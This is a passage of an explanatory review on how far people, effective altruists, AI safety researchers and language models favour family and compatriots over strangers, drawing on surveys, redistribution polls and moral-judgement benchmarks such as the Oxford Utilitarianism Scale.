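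The drop was smaller among people who identified with all humanity, meaning that they felt close to and concerned about people anywhere in the world (the correlation was −.37). They gave more concern to the fringe groups but about the same to family and friends. Here too the scale has a ceiling. Nearly everyone rated family close to 3, so the size of the drop depended almost entirely on how much concern respondents gave to outsiders.

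Zhao and colleagues showed 76 people a picture of the Earth with a text about the human family, and showed 75 others a blank picture. The drop was 1.20 points in the first group and 1.58 in the second, which suggests that it can shrink, at least for a few minutes. But the researchers had just asked the first group how they would "uphold the human family", so some of them may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

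The same studies included the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, and people who scored higher on impartial beneficence showed a smaller drop. The correlations were only −.18 to −.32, so beneficence scores accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation. This is roughly what one would expect, since four of the five statements behind the score are not about favouring those close to us.

All 1,052 participants were Chinese and recruited online, in groups with average ages between 23 and 25. The figures can't be applied to the West, particularly because impartial beneficence and willingness to harm correlated at .54 to .73 in these groups, compared with about .1 in most Western samples. Either young Chinese adults connect the two attitudes much as Western moral philosophers do, or many of them tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

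### Values that nearly everyone endorses

The evidence most favourable to impartialism comes from questions about general values and global policy. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asks people how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. He defines universalism as concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, including equality, a world at peace and protecting the environment. Benevolence is concern for the people one deals with regularly. Across dozens of countries, Schwartz and Anat Bardi found that people usually rank benevolence first and universalism near the top.

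High ratings for universalism show that few people are indifferent to the rest of the world, but not that they care about it as much as about those close to them. The value that usually ranks first is one that favors some people over others. Rating "a world at peace" as supremely important also requires no sacrifice. In Crimston and colleagues' second study, people who rated universalism highly were more willing than others to give imaginary money to animal and environmental charities, but no more willing to give a kidney to someone outside the family.

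Surveys about global redistribution at least mention a cost. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) asked 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about a Global Climate Scheme, in which companies would have to buy rights to emit carbon and the money would fund an equal basic income for every adult on Earth. The survey explained that the typical person in the respondent's own country would lose money and the world's poorest would gain. Still, 76 per cent of the Europeans and 54 per cent of the Americans supported it.

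#### Do they mean it?

People might say yes to look generous, so Fabre and colleagues also estimated support without asking anyone directly about the scheme. They showed people a list of policies and asked only how many they supported. Some lists included the scheme and others did not. The average count was 0.62 higher when it was included, which implies that about 62 per cent of people supported it. The direct question found 65 per cent support, a difference small enough to be chance.

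The researchers then asked people to sign a petition and told them the result would go to the head of state's office. Support fell by 7 points in Europe, to 69 per cent, and did not clearly change in the United States. In another test, people chose between two political programmes made up of randomly drawn policies. Only one programme included the scheme, and 60 per cent of Europeans and 58 per cent of non-Republican Americans chose it.

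These checks make it hard to dismiss the support as politeness, but it is less firm than the headline figures suggest. Support was 11 points lower among Americans who first read six arguments against the scheme and three in favour. When people gave their views on the scheme in their own words, about a quarter mentioned the environment and only about a tenth mentioned poverty. Many supporters seem to want a stable climate, which would benefit them and their children too.

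#### Whom people defend when they vote

Respondents to the same survey also said which group they defend when they vote. Twenty-two per cent chose humans and 20 per cent chose all sentient beings, so 42 per cent looked beyond their country. A third chose their fellow citizens or Europeans, and only 15 per cent chose themselves and their family. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 12,001 people in eleven high-income countries, in which 45 per cent chose humans or sentient beings. The share was 50 per cent in Europe and 30 per cent in Japan.

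This survey question comes closer than any other to showing a Western majority for impartial concern. But it is about voting, and many people think that voters, like judges, should set their own ties aside. Someone who votes on behalf of humanity may still spend their savings on their children. Someone can also choose "humans" without believing that a Kenyan counts as much as a compatriot, since compatriots are human too.

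Fabre and colleagues also asked people how much of a $100 prize they would donate if they won it. People were as willing to give to poor Africans as to the poor in their own country, except for Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or had not voted. This is good evidence against a strong national bias in small gifts. But the Africans were presumably much poorer, so a donor who cared equally about both groups would have had reason to give the Africans more.

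### Supporting aid while ranking compatriots first

In the Global Universalism Survey, even people who split money equally between a compatriot and a foreigner agreed, on average, that their government should focus on the poor at home. This view is compatible with majority support for sending money abroad. A voter can put her compatriots first and still want to help foreigners, because a dollar does far more good in a very poor country.

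Fabre notes that income per person, adjusted for local prices, is 28 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. Suppose, as in the model of splitting $1,000, that the benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to one divided by the recipient's income. A dollar then does 28 times as much good for an average person in a low-income country. If a voter gives a compatriot *w* times the weight of a foreigner, moving a dollar abroad does more good by her own lights whenever

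w / 28 < 1

so she should favour the transfer unless she weighs compatriots more than 28 times as heavily. A voter who counts a compatriot ten times as much as a foreigner, which is about as far from impartial beneficence as most people get, should still support some aid.

The amount she supports would reveal her weights. Someone with *w* = 10 would stop once the gap in incomes had shrunk to ten to one, while someone who weighed everyone equally would keep going until incomes were level, as long as the transfers did no damage. Pollsters seldom ask about transfers that large. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports that 73.5 per cent of people in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, support rich countries giving 0.5 per cent of their national income to the governments of poor ones, and that 59.5 per cent said they would donate 0.5 per cent of their own income.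 For someone earning £40,000, that is £200 a year. The parent could agree to this with little effect on her tutoring budget.

Fabre did ask about much larger sums. Sixty-one per cent said governments should cooperate to bring all countries to similar levels of income per person by the end of the century, and 26 per cent said they should not. In an interactive task, nearly half of the respondents designed a redistribution of world income that would leave them poorer. The average design moved more than 5 per cent of world income from rich to poor. These answers are harder to reconcile with heavy favouritism towards compatriots. Still, respondents were not told what convergence would cost, and moving a slider in the task did not cost them any money.

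Support for spending abroad is rather weaker when it has to compete with spending at home. Most people want to help the world's poor, but most would fund other things first. Before respondents knew the survey's topic, Fabre asked them to divide the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses. Eighty-seven per cent gave something to public services in low-income countries, but the average share was 17.5 per cent, slightly below the 20 per cent that an equal split would give.

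### What the aid polls ask

Support for aid depends heavily on who pays and on what conditions.

| What the survey asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should rich countries give 0.5% of national income to poor countries' governments? (*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*) | OECD countries | 73.5% support it |
| Should they give it directly to people in poor countries? (same source) | OECD countries | 70.7% support it |
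| Should developed countries give at least 0.7% of national income in aid? (Fabre, 2025 survey) | United States; United Kingdom | 67%; 65% of those who took a side |
| Should your country's aid rise or fall, given what it now spends? (Fabre and colleagues, 2023 survey) | United States and four European countries | 17% increase it; 45% increase it on conditions; under 16% cut it |
| Should "my taxes" go towards solving global problems? (Fabre, 2025 survey) | Eleven high-income countries | 41% agree; 28% disagree |

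The American and British figures leave out people who were indifferent, so support looks higher than it would as a share of everyone. In the fourth question, 73 per cent of those who wanted more aid on conditions wanted to be sure that the money reached people in need, and 48 per cent wanted other rich countries to pay more too. A politician could quote the same survey to say that 62 per cent of people want more aid or that only 17 per cent want more unconditionally.

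Support falls when the question mentions "my taxes", as one would expect if many people picture someone else paying. In Fabre and colleagues' survey, higher taxes on the wealthiest were the most popular way to fund more aid among those who wanted it.

Governments have been moving the other way. In 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, its main aid agency, and Britain announced a cut in aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to help pay for defence. In Fabre's 2025 survey, people were 4 percentage points less likely to choose a randomly assembled political programme if it included a cut to development aid. That is a small penalty, and hardly anyone named global inequality when asked which important issues public debate neglects. Their most common worry was the cost of living. A government can therefore cut aid against the wishes of most voters and lose very few votes.

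### The "order of love"

In January 2025, US vice president JD Vance, a Catholic, defended his government's approach to immigration by appealing to an old Christian idea. He told Fox News that you love your family first, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world. He said that much of the far left had inverted this order. When critics objected, he told them to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "order of love", a phrase that goes back to Augustine.

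Pope Francis replied in February, in a letter to the American bishops about mass deportations. He did not name Vance, but he denied that Christian love spreads outwards step by step from one's own interests to other people and groups. He wrote that the true order of love is found in the parable of the Good Samaritan, which is about a love open to everyone without exception.

Vance's order roughly describes how most people care. Family and friends come first in every study of moral circles described here, and foreigners come well below compatriots. He was wrong about the inversion, at least for liberals in general, since Law and colleagues found the same order among them. Law told Dolan that the study takes no position on whether people ought to care in this order.

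Accepting the order also doesn't settle how much to spend on strangers. Thomas Aquinas, whose account of it shaped Catholic teaching, held that we should generally do more for those closest to us, but that a person should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if the father's need is less urgent. On Aquinas's view, the parent could accept Vance's whole ranking and still have good reason to buy the bednets, because her daughter is doing reasonably well at school and the child in Malawi may die.

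## Effective altruists and AI safety researchers compared with the public

Effective altruists are probably the group in the West most likely to depart from the usual order of concern. Their movement asks people to weigh everyone's interests equally when they try to do good. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 self-described effective altruists, 65 living donors who had given an organ to a stranger, and a control group of 176 people from Prolific who belonged to neither group.

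Organ donors make a useful comparison because their actions, rather than their philosophy, set them apart. All 65 donors in the comparison had given a kidney, and eight had also given liver or marrow. Only 473 Americans received a kidney from an anonymous living stranger in 2021, according to *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022).

Effective altruists and organ donors both scored higher than controls on the impartial beneficence half of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, and effective altruists scored highest. The article's main text does not give the size of these gaps. All three groups also completed a scale of "expansive altruism", the willingness to spend one's own time and money on distant others, which is strongly correlated with impartial beneficence (.62 among 259 Americans). On that scale, effective altruists scored 0.94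 standard deviations above controls and organ donors 0.51.

Effective altruists were also more willing to accept instrumental harm, which means harming some people for the good of others. They scored 0.96 standard deviations above controls and 1.18 above organ donors. If the scores follow a bell curve, about five in six effective altruists scored higher than the average control. Organ donors scored no higher than controls. Amormino and colleagues had likewise found that 61 kidney donors endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than 58 controls did, but not instrumental harm.

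Effective altruists' acceptance of instrumental harm conflicts with the movement's founding texts, which reject it. *Mapping the moral architecture* suggests that some members may have been signalling their allegiance to consequentialism and would not act on these answers, but the study did not test whether they would. Still, effective altruists resemble utilitarian philosophers in accepting both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, while organ donors accept only impartial beneficence.

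### Concern for friends and family

The study's best evidence on strong impartialism comes from the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Effective altruists and organ donors both showed more concern than controls for every category of people beyond friends and family, including villains. Organ donors showed about as much concern for their own friends and family as controls did, while effective altruists showed less than both groups.

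This is what one would expect of people who think it wrong to favour those close to them, but it doesn't mean that effective altruists put strangers first. Nearly everyone gives friends and family the top score, so a group can differ noticeably only by scoring lower. Moving one close friend from the inner circle to the outer one lowers a person's score by one point out of nine. Because the zones refer to obligation as well as concern, an effective altruist who denies having special obligations might move a friend outwards without being any less fond of that friend.

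Age could also explain some of the difference. The effective altruists were 32 on average and two-thirds were men, while the organ donors were 53 and two-thirds were women. Many of the effective altruists probably had no children yet, and people may feel differently about "family" once they become parents.

On a separate questionnaire about loyalty, effective altruists valued loyalty to family less than organ donors and controls did. Organ donors valued loyalty to their group more than the other two groups did, although on another measure of loyalty both effective altruists and organ donors scored below controls. In all three groups, people who valued group loyalty tended to be more willing to help distant others, while those who valued family loyalty tended to be less willing. The researchers suggest that some altruists may have had a very large group in mind, such as humanity.

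The organ donors show that someone can do a great deal for a stranger without caring less about her family. This is easier with a kidney because donating one seldom means choosing between them. The parent with $5,500 could give a kidney to a stranger next month and still pay the tutor, and she would face a conflict only if her daughter needed a kidney too. With money she does have to choose, because she can't spend on her daughter what she gives for bednets.

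Everett and colleagues found that people expect someone who puts strangers first to be a worse friend and spouse. This doesn't seem to be true of organ donors. In a 2024 study cited in *Mapping the moral architecture*, people close to organ donors did not report worse relationships than other people did, and were about as altruistic themselves. Law and colleagues leave to future research whether the friends and spouses of effective altruists would say the same.

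### What they do for strangers

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports how the same 360 people gave, judged and chose. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was from the controls.

| Measure | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income given to charity | 1.01 | 0.58 |
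| Approval of helping distant strangers instead of someone closer | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Giving money to others instead of keeping it (imaginary) | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Choosing life-saving charities over life-improving ones | 0.73 | 0.48 |

Effective altruists said they gave 15.6 per cent of their income to charity on average, compared with 10.5 per cent for organ donors and 3.7 per cent for controls. The typical effective altruist probably gives less than that, because the answers varied so widely (a standard deviation of 18 points) that a few very large givers must have raised the average. All of these figures are self-reported, and some of the answers are hard to believe. The controls, for example, said they spent 9 per cent of their time volunteering, which is about ten hours a week even if they meant only waking hours.

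The second row of the table comes closest to the parent's choice. Participants read eight short stories and rated how acceptable the choice in each was. In one, a person gives money to a United Nations charity for people abroad instead of helping a friend. Organ donors approved as much as effective altruists did, even though they had ordinary concern for friends and family. But people can find a choice acceptable without thinking it is a duty, so these ratings don't show who regards impartial giving as a duty and who regards it as optional.

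Effective altruists who scored higher on impartial beneficence held more impartial attitudes, but they did not report giving a larger share of their income or time. They also did not choose life-saving charities more often in the one task with real money, where each participant's choices determined what happened to one dollar. Perhaps nearly everyone in the group gives out of commitment to the movement, whatever their exact views. Or people who endorse the strictest principles may be no better than others at living by them.

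#### Sympathy and reasoning

Some philosophers and psychologists hold that empathy makes people favour those they can see and know, and that impartial helping requires overriding it with reason. Results from the two groups of altruists only partly support this idea. Effective altruists enjoyed hard thinking more than controls did and solved more puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Their concern for people who suffer was ordinary, and they were worse than controls at telling which emotion a written sentence would evoke. The movement's own 2018 survey also measured this kind of concern and nothing stood out, according to *Personality traits associated with being involved in EA*, a discussion on the movement's online forum.

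Organ donors had more sympathy and scored lower on psychopathy than controls. They did worse on one set of reasoning puzzles and better on another.

Within the groups, people who scored higher on empathy or reasoning tended to have more impartial attitudes and make more impartial choices. Among effective altruists, empathy predicted approval of helping distant strangers even after the researchers controlled for reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the view that sympathy mainly hinders impartiality. Law and colleagues also found that effective altruists who scored higher on reasoning reported giving a smaller share of their income, and suggested that good reasoners may think more about what else they could do with the money.

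These findings are all correlations, so they cannot show that raising people's empathy or improving their reasoning would make them more impartial. People may instead become more sympathetic towards strangers through years of helping them.

#### How typical were the participants?

The researchers recruited effective altruists through the movement's forum, a chat channel for donors and Peter Singer's Twitter account, and paid each of them $15. They dropped 87 of the 206 who passed an initial fraud check, for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with someone else. People who read the forum and have time for a long questionnaire are presumably more committed than the average member, so the study may exaggerate how much the movement as a whole differs from the public. About a quarter of the remaining 119 lived in Africa, Asia or South America, so the results don't describe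 only Western effective altruists, though the researchers matched controls to the effective altruists by nationality, age and sex.

### People who pledge a tenth of their income

Members of Giving What We Can, an organisation close to the effective altruism movement, pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income to charity. The NonProfit Times' *Revenue And Characteristics Of Donors With Empathy* puts the number of signatories at 9,137, from 104 countries. *Who gives?* (Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom, 2023) compared pledgers with people who had not signed. The pledgers had wider moral circles and scored higher on impartial beneficence. They also scored somewhat higher on instrumental harm, though the evidence for this was weaker.

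This makes pledgers look more like effective altruists than like organ donors, which is expected because many of them are effective altruists. They too enjoyed effortful thinking more than other people. Unlike the effective altruists in Law's study, they were better than average at reading an emotion, in this case fear in photographs of faces. The two tests are very different, so both results could be right, but together they give little support to the stereotype of the cold, calculating donor.

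Wilks and colleagues had also expected pledgers to always look for the best option in life, but found that they did this less than other people. Someone can choose charities carefully without taking the same care over restaurants. PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity are more morally expansive and open minded* points out that the study did not measure income or social status. A tenth of a large salary is much easier to spare, so some of what seems distinctive about pledgers may be true of well-off people in general.

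The pledge is compatible with a good deal of partiality. If the parent earns $55,000, she keeps her promise by giving away $5,500, a tenth of her income, and may spend the remaining $49,500 on her own household. A strong impartialist would say that she should give much more.

### Expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus

A group of psychologists sympathetic to effective altruism wanted to know who finds its ideas appealing on first hearing them. They did not rely on the Oxford scale because they thought effective altruism requires neither extreme sacrifice nor complete impartiality. In their view, a person can put her loved ones first and still qualify, as long as she also takes distant people into account. This view matches the movement's official statements, and it means that people with effective altruist leanings cannot all be counted as strong impartialists.

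They wrote two sets of six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Those for expansive altruism run roughly as follows:

- Once my family and I have the basics, I want to spend a significant part of my money or time on improving the world.
- I would make significant sacrifices for needy people I will never meet.
- People in rich countries should give away a substantial part of their income.
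- I would change careers if that improved the lives of people in need.
- We should put a lot of weight on people who will live thousands of years from now, even compared with people alive today.
- Suffering matters about equally, whatever the species of the one who suffers.

The other six measure effectiveness-focus, which is the readiness to choose the option that does the most good even when the choice is uncomfortable. They ask people to imagine that they have limited resources and several good uses for them:

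- Helping one person is worth less than helping two people just as much.
- Doing the most good for the resources spent is the most important consideration.
- You should follow the evidence even if your emotions favour another option.
- It is right not to help one person if that lets you help more people.
- You should usually help the larger group, even if this seems unfair.
- It is wrong to do a little good when you could do much more.

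Americans on Mechanical Turk averaged 4.4 on both the expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus scales, slightly above the midpoint. The scales correlated at only .23, so many people are generous without caring much about effectiveness, and vice versa. In Law's study, for example, organ donors scored above controls on expansive altruism but 0.43 standard deviations below them on effectiveness-focus. Effective altruists scored 1.06 standard deviations above controls on effectiveness-focus.

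Because the correlation is weak, few people score high on both scales. Among the American participants, 14 per cent scored 5 or more on both. Given the average of 4.4 and the spread of the answers, roughly 29 per cent should score that high on any one scale. The share scoring 5 or more on both would therefore be about 9 per cent if the scales were uncorrelated, and 29 per cent if the same people scored high on each.

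| Participants | 4 or more on both | 5 or more on both | 6 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 534 Americans on Mechanical Turk | 49% | 14% | 3% |
| 96 students at New York University | 39% | 6% | 2% |
| 226 effective altruists | 95% | 81% | 33% |

An effective altruist was thus nearly six times as likely as an American online participant to average 5 or more on both scales. The gap is real, but the researchers partly created it by dropping statements that failed to predict interest in effective altruism, which left those that effective altruists tend to agree with. Effective altruists have also read and discussed these ideas, often for years, and some may have scored much lower before they joined the movement.

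The other samples are at best a rough guide to the public's views. A tendency to agree with statements raises scores, as it does on the Oxford scale, and so does a wish to appear generous. The 6 per cent at New York University was about six students recruited through the business school, so the true share among such students could easily be between 2 and 13 per cent. A teaching assistant at Stanford later gave the scales to 27 first-year students in a course on preventing human extinction, and only one averaged above 5 on both.

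None of the twelve statements requires treating a relative like a stranger, and the first allows people to look after their families before helping anyone else. The parent could agree with all twelve, give a fifth of her income to the most effective charities she can find, and still set aside $5,500 for her daughter before deciding how much she can spare. She would count among the 14 per cent even though she rejects strong impartialism. The share of the public that accepts strong impartialism could therefore be much smaller than 14 per cent, and the share of effective altruists who accept it could be well below 81 per cent.

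A more direct way to find strong impartialists is to ask how much people care about others in different relationships to them. *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others Across Social Relationships* (2025) did this and found that people who endorse impartial beneficence care more evenly about others. This doesn't mean they care about everyone equally, but the same method would work well for studying effective altruists.

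### AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Many work on alignment, the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The field has close ties to effective altruism, and people often speak of the two as one community, but their memberships only partly overlap. An effective altruist may spend an entire career working on malaria, and an alignment researcher may never have donated to charity.

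The most useful comparison comes from two 2024 surveys by AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. One surveyed about 250 effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work, and the other surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. The researchers worked at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as at universities and small non-profits, and 18 per cent of them helped lead an alignment organisation.

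| | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Age | mostly over 30 | mostly under 30 |
| Men | about 60% | 84% |
| Politically progressive | about 80% | about 55% |
| Conservative | 2 people | 4 people |
| Involved for two years or more | about 65% | about 40% |

Both communities are younger, more left-leaning and more male than any Western public, and they have hardly any conservatives. But on some points, especially politics, they differ from each other nearly as much as from outsiders. Men were also the majority in other samples of effective altruists, making up 63 per cent of the 226 who took the two scales and 66 per cent of those in Law's study.

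#### Different moral outlooks

AE Studio also measured three moral values: compassion (care for the vulnerable and helping people according to their need), liberty (freedom from government control, including the right to personal wealth), and traditionalism (respect for authority and custom). Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, but effective altruists scored higher on compassion and lower on liberty than alignment researchers did.

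The survey compared both groups' personality scores with figures for the general population. Effective altruists scored higher than the public on agreeableness, a trait that includes kindness and readiness to cooperate. Alignment researchers did not, and if anything scored slightly lower.

These results give some reason to expect that alignment researchers would score lower than effective altruists on impartial beneficence. One statement on the Oxford scale condemns keeping money one doesn't need, and people who strongly value personal liberty may well reject it. But this is a guess, because the survey's published results include no measure of impartial beneficence and no question about choosing between relatives and strangers. Compassion is a poor substitute for such a measure, since a person can feel deep sympathy for the vulnerable and still think she owes her own children more than anyone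 else's.

The survey found that more than 70 per cent of the two groups combined were very patient, meaning they would wait for a larger sum of money instead of taking a smaller one now. The questions were about the respondents' own money, so a patient answer could reflect careful saving for retirement rather than concern for future generations.

AE Studio's survey also relied on volunteers. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. That reward appeals most to people who like giving to charity. Recruiting this way may also have missed researchers at AI companies who have no connection with either forum, and they are probably the least like effective altruists. The survey reflects the field in 2024, before many of its newer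 members joined.

#### Effective altruists who worry about AI

Effective altruists disagree about AI. Those in AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than reducing the risks from AI, and only about a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on the long-term future. They had expected other members to be keener on reducing AI risks and on the long-term future. The survey must have understated support for both, because it excluded effective altruists who do technical alignment work. Among the 226 effective altruists who took the two scales, 48 per cent chose the long-term future or the risk of human extinction as the most important cause, and 34 per cent chose global poverty.

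Those who chose the long-term future scored higher on expansive altruism than those who chose poverty, 5.9 against 5.3. This is weak evidence that effective altruists who worry about extinction are more impartial, because one of the six statements is about people who will live thousands of years from now, and agreeing with it is close to being the reason for choosing that cause. If the long-term future group rated this statement two points higher than the poverty group did, it alone would account for over half of the gap. Concern for people in the distant future is also a poor measure of whether someone favors her own family.

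### Why someone might work on AI safety

Choosing to work on AI safety doesn't require believing in impartial beneficence. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone has reason to work on preventing that for her own sake and her children's. Others enjoy the technical problems, or want an interesting and well-paid job.

Fear for one's family is a weaker motive for AI safety work than it first appears. Suppose a parent is offered a job in alignment research and believes her whole career there would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. That would improve her daughter's chance of survival by one in a million, which is hardly worth a pay cut that would mean giving up her daughter's tutor. Across a world of 8 billion people, it would save 8,000 lives on average. If she reasons this way and still makes a real sacrifice to take the job, concern for strangers probably played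 a large part.

Yet she does not have to care about strangers as much as she cares about her daughter. Suppose she gives her daughter 1,000 times the weight of anyone else. The benefit to her daughter is then worth 1,000 × 0.000001, or a thousandth of a stranger's life, while the benefit to everyone else is still worth about 8,000 strangers' lives. Nearly all of her reason to take the job comes from the benefit to strangers, even though she is very far from impartial.

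A career in AI safety is very weak evidence of strong impartialism, even when the person chose it for the good of humanity. People who care vastly more about their own children than about strangers can make the same choice, because so many strangers are at stake. Finding out how many AI safety researchers are strong impartialists would require asking them about cases where few lives are at stake, such as the choice between saving three strangers' children and saving one's own child, which was the subject of a statement dropped from the Oxford scale.

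## How language models answer the same questions

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same questionnaires as people. They have no body, money or family, so they sacrifice nothing by agreeing that someone should give up a kidney or treat a daughter like a stranger. Their answers still matter because people who would have to make such sacrifices ask them for advice.

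In an early study, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. They turned each statement of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale into a pair of short cases, such as giving up a leg to save someone's life and refusing to do so. Delphi agreed with every case of impartial beneficence and no case of instrumental harm. But it could only label an act good, bad or discretionary, so its answers can't distinguish duties from optional good deeds, a problem familiar from the research on people.

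### The Greatest Good Benchmark

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) gave the scale's nine statements to 15 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The original instructions label only three of the seven answers (1, 4 and 7), and models are easily swayed by which answers a prompt mentions, so the study used six new versions of the instructions that list all seven. Some versions use numbers, some use only words, and others reverse the order of the answers or the meaning of the numbers, so that 7 stands for strong disagreement. Averaging across the versions should roughly cancel out any tendency to pick high numbers or whichever answer comes first.

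Each model answered each of the nine statements ten times under each of the six versions, or 540 times in all. It had to copy out the statement and reason about it before answering. When a model's answers to the same statement varied between agreement and disagreement, the researchers discarded the average as uninformative. This removed 5 of the 30 scores.

Nine statements give limited evidence about a model's morals, so the researchers had GPT-4 write 110 more in the same style. Three experts in utilitarianism rated these, and 90 remained after corrections. Nine models took the longer test, and no model's average beneficence score changed by more than 0.7 points. The results therefore don't depend on the exact wording of the original nine statements. But GPT-4 used those statements as examples, so it may have reproduced their weaknesses, including how little they cover family. The researchers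 also had no human answers to the 90 statements for comparison.

The table shows the 11 models with usable scores on both halves of the original scale. The last row shows the 282 Americans from Mechanical Turk whom Marraffini and colleagues used to represent the public.

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
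| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| American public | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Of the fourteen models with a usable beneficence score, eleven averaged above the public, and for ten the difference was statistically significant. On instrumental harm, all but one of the models in the table scored below the public. A general habit of agreeing can't explain this pattern, because it would have raised both scores.

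The typical model's answers don't fit any school of moral philosophy. Among the philosophers who took the scale, those who scored high on beneficence usually scored high on harm too, but Gemini 1.0 Pro strongly endorses beneficence and rejects harm. Marraffini and colleagues call this combination an "artificial morality", but some people come fairly close to it. Kidney donors, for example, endorse impartial beneficence more than other people and are no more willing to accept harm.

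The larger models are closer to the public than to any school of moral philosophy. GPT-4 matched the public's beneficence score almost exactly, and Claude 3 Opus came within about half a point on both halves of the scale. How close a model appears also depends on which public it is compared with. Claude 3 Haiku's 4.43 is well above the American average but only slightly above the 4.33 average of the German volunteers of 2019.

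The finding that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence holds mainly for the smaller ones. All 15 models date from 2023 and 2024, and the scores of the three that appear to be the largest, judging by their names, give no reason to expect high scores from their successors. A high score also doesn't show that a model rejects partiality, because the benchmark doesn't report answers to the statement about favouritism separately.

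### Copies of a model in discussion

Many systems now have several models work on a problem together. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, compared how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed a dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree on how acceptable the act was, and then each gave a private rating from 1 to 7. All six models rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable in groups than alone.

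The researchers used the Oxford scale to find out why, since groups might have become either more impartial or more willing to harm. The paper's text reports that impartial beneficence rose significantly in groups when the researchers pooled the six models. But its table of results for each model shows that beneficence fell in five of the six, significantly in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ, while willingness to harm rose significantly in five.

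A pooled rise is hard to reconcile with five falls and one negligible rise, so either the pooled result or the table may be wrong. If the table is right, groups became more willing to harm people and, if anything, less committed to helping strangers. The scale would then give little support to the paper's suggestion that greater impartiality drives the shift in some models.

A sample discussion in the paper suggests a simpler cause, which is that copies of an agreeable model may talk each other into higher ratings. The discussion concerns a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children for a fatal experiment or lose both. The first copy gave handing over one child a rating of 2 out of 7. Each copy then praised the other's points and added another consideration in favour, and the ratings climbed to 6, with one copy going up to 7 in private. Both children are the parent's own, so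 impartiality between relatives and strangers played no part. Software that classifies emotions in text also labelled 33 per cent of the groups' arguments as mainly expressing approval, compared with 12 per cent of those that models wrote alone.

### Relatives, strangers and foreigners

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) come closer to testing partiality in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They used dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to help others. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They then changed one detail by making the hostages the decision-maker's family, describing the hostages' suffering vividly, or spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule.

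In a survey of 132 people covering 20 dilemmas, the family version had the largest effect, making people about 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Spelling out the benefits raised that likelihood by only 8 points. Among the 22 models, the benefits mattered most on average and family ties least, though family ties still moved the models in the same direction as people. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to suffering and family ties than to benefits.

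These dilemmas show how far a model will bend a rule for a relative, but not whether it would save a relative before a stranger. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) has a similar limit. In its cases, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

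On average, the models answered that reporting was right, and that they would do it, in more than 90 per cent of cases. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and much less often when the culprit was close to them. The models therefore predicted loyalty in people but gave it little weight in their own answers. This is weak evidence of strong impartialism, because the parent with $5,500 could report her brother for beating someone up and still hire the tutor for her daughter.

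Language models show more partiality when they play human characters. In a simulation described in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), characters run by models could give some of their own health to others. They gave life-saving help to relatives more often than to non-relatives, even when the researchers had assigned them universal moral principles.

A language model has no compatriots, which makes it hard to test whether it favours them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) instead fitted a curve to each model's choices to estimate how many lives in one country it treated as equal to a given number in another. GPT-4o valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. An impartial model would value lives equally in every country. GPT-4o did not, but it also didn't favour its developer's home country, the United States.

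### What models say and what they choose

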